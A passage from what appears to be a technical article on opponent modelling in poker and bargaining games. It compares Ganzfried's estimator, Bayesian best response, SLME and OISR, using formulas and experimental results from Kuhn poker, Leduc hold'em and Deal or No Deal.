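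The estimate converges to the opponent's true policy if the learner has a set of its own policies whose results together fit only one opponent policy, and if it plays each of them in a share of hands that does not shrink to zero. Ganzfried warns that reaching every one of the opponent's decisions is not enough, and that a learner that always best-responds to its current model may not collect the necessary observations.

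Ganzfried tested the methods on 100 random opponents in Kuhn poker, using ten sampled candidates for each. These are the average expected winnings after 3,000 hands, with the two benchmarks that know the opponent's policy:

| Method | Dollars per hand |
|---|---|
| Best response to the true policy | 0.576 |
| Ganzfried's estimator | 0.573 |
| Bayesian best response | 0.557 |
| Response to one candidate drawn from the posterior | 0.547 |
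| Response to the most probable candidate | 0.537 |
| Most profitable equilibrium policy | 0.173 |

In practice, Bayesian best response missed about 3% of the possible winnings because it did not converge. A player's strategy in Kuhn poker covers only six decisions, but Ganzfried expects the number of candidates needed for good results to grow very quickly in larger games.

### Mixing candidates instead of choosing between them

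Nguyen and colleagues' Strategy Library Mixture Estimation (SLME) keeps the list of candidate policies but models the opponent as a mixture of them. In this model, the opponent picks one policy from the list before each play of the game, with fixed probabilities, and follows it until that play ends. The learner estimates these probabilities by maximum likelihood.

It does this by expectation-maximisation, starting with equal weights *w*ₘ. The new weight of each library policy *m* is the average, over all *n* plays, of the probability under the current weights that *m* produced what the learner saw:

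$$w_m \leftarrow \frac{1}{n} \sum_{t=1}^{n} \frac{w_m\, q_t^m}{\sum_r w_r\, q_t^r}$$

where *q*ₜᵐ is the probability of observation *t* under policy *m*, summed over everything that the learner could not see.

In the example with heads and tails, each round is one play. The weight of the 0.9 candidate rises from 0.5 to 0.58 after the first update, then to 0.609 and 0.619 after the next two, and converges to the exact value of 0.625. For a library of *M* policies, the average log-likelihood after *k* updates is within ln *M*/(*k* + 1) of the best any mixture could achieve.

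Their other method, Observation-Induced Strategy Reconstruction (OISR), needs no library. It has much the same aim as Ganzfried's estimator but leaves out every opponent decision that could not have occurred in any observed play. Those decisions do not affect the likelihood, so the learner can set them to their most probable values under the prior without worsening the fit.

For the remaining decisions, OISR divides each uncertain observation among its possible causes. If the current model folds the queen 20% of the time and the jack 60% of the time, a fold against the learner's king counts as 0.25 of a folded queen and 0.75 of a folded jack. The method then updates the probability of each action *a* in each situation *s*:

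$$\hat\pi(a \mid s) = \frac{N(s,a) + \lambda(s,a)}{\sum_{a'} \big[N(s,a') + \lambda(s,a')\big]}$$

*N* is the expected count and λ is a pseudocount from the prior. If the pseudocounts are chosen well, repeating the two steps leads to the best fit overall.

If the opponent's policy is fixed and the learner keeps trying every possible sequence of its own actions, both methods converge to models that are observationally equivalent to that policy, and regret falls to zero. SLME also requires the opponent to be representable, meaning that some mixture of the library is equivalent to the opponent's policy. Unlike Ganzfried's theorem, these results do not require the observations to identify a single policy, because any equivalent model is just as useful.

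### How much data each assumption saves

Nguyen and colleagues compared the methods in Leduc hold'em and in Deal or No Deal, a bargaining game in which two players make up to three alternating proposals for dividing items. Neither player sees how the other values the items. The libraries held 48 policies for Leduc and 60 for each of two sizes of the bargaining game. Each opponent in one group followed a single library policy, and each in another group picked one of up to 32 library policies at random before each play. Opponents in a third group had random action probabilities in every situation, and no mixture of library policies could represent them.

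The learner first observed plays in which it acted at random, then computed a best response to its model. The researchers divided its regret by the regret of a uniform model, which gives every legal action equal probability, so a score of 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than the uniform model. They measured data in plays per information set. An information set is one situation as the opponent sees it, such as holding a queen and facing a bet, and Leduc has 468 for each player.

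The table shows the smallest amounts of data tested in Leduc with which each method scored below 0.07, when its own assumption about the opponent was true:

| Assumption about the opponent | Method | Plays observed |
|---|---|---|
| Always follows one library policy | Bayesian best response | 5 |
| Picks a library policy before each play | SLME | 47 |
| Follows some fixed policy | OISR | 4,680 or 46,800, depending on the opponent |

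With one play per information set, SLME scored below 0.01 against representable opponents in all three games. The methods without a library did not reach that level even with 100 times as much data.

Bayesian best response did less well against opponents that mixed library policies, scoring between 0.07 and 0.15. This fits the theory, since the posterior tends to settle on one candidate even when only a mixture is right. The drop in performance was moderate because the best response to one library policy often does fairly well against a mixture of several.

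Against opponents that no mixture could represent, both library methods did about as well as the uniform model or worse, even with 100 plays per information set. With that much data, OISR scored between 0.021 and 0.058 across the three games. For opponents with random action probabilities, the uniform model is the average opponent, so responding to it is the best a learner can do before seeing any play. The library methods therefore gained nothing from up to 46,800 hands of Leduc.

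These opponents were a severe test. Nguyen and colleagues calculated how far each was from the nearest mixture of library policies, and in Leduc the KL divergence was at least 0.24 nats per play. The opponents' action probabilities were also random, so observing an opponent in one situation didn't help predict what it would do in another. Human players and commercial programs usually have more consistent habits, and a mixture of policies from a good library may approximate them closely but not exactly. The experiments did not include opponents like these, which are probably the most common in practice.

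OISR scored comparably to Ganzfried's estimator, with 0.058 against 0.040 in Leduc and 0.021 against 0.022 in the small bargaining game. On average, OISR was 269 times faster when the learner acted first and 32 times faster when it acted second. In the large bargaining game, some fits with Ganzfried's estimator had not finished after six days. Across all opponents in Leduc, a much weaker prior would have roughly halved OISR's score at the largest amount of data, from 0.039 to 0.020.

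In another test, the learner played 4,680 hands of Leduc and updated its model and its response after every hand. Against representable opponents, SLME's score fell below 0.01 within 110 hands. Against unrepresentable opponents, OISR averaged 0.49 and Ganzfried's estimator 0.54. The remaining methods averaged between 1.6 and 3.9, much worse than if they had kept the uniform model throughout.

The guarantee for OISR requires exploration, but exploring made the learner's results worse in this test. When the learner played randomly with probability 0.1 at each decision, its average score against the unrepresentable opponents worsened from 0.49 to 1.4. The random actions lost money immediately, and 4,680 hands were too few for better information to recover the loss.

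A learner that is unsure whether its library is adequate could add a fitted model such as OISR's as one more candidate. Suppose the fitted model receives 10% of the prior. If the library turns out to contain the right policy, then by the grain of truth argument, the learner's predictions fall behind those of the library alone by at most ln(1/0.9), or 0.11 nats, over the whole game. If the library is wrong, the posterior will shift to the fitted model once that model predicts better. In a game like Leduc, this could take thousands of hands, and until then the learner would respond mainly to the wrong policies.
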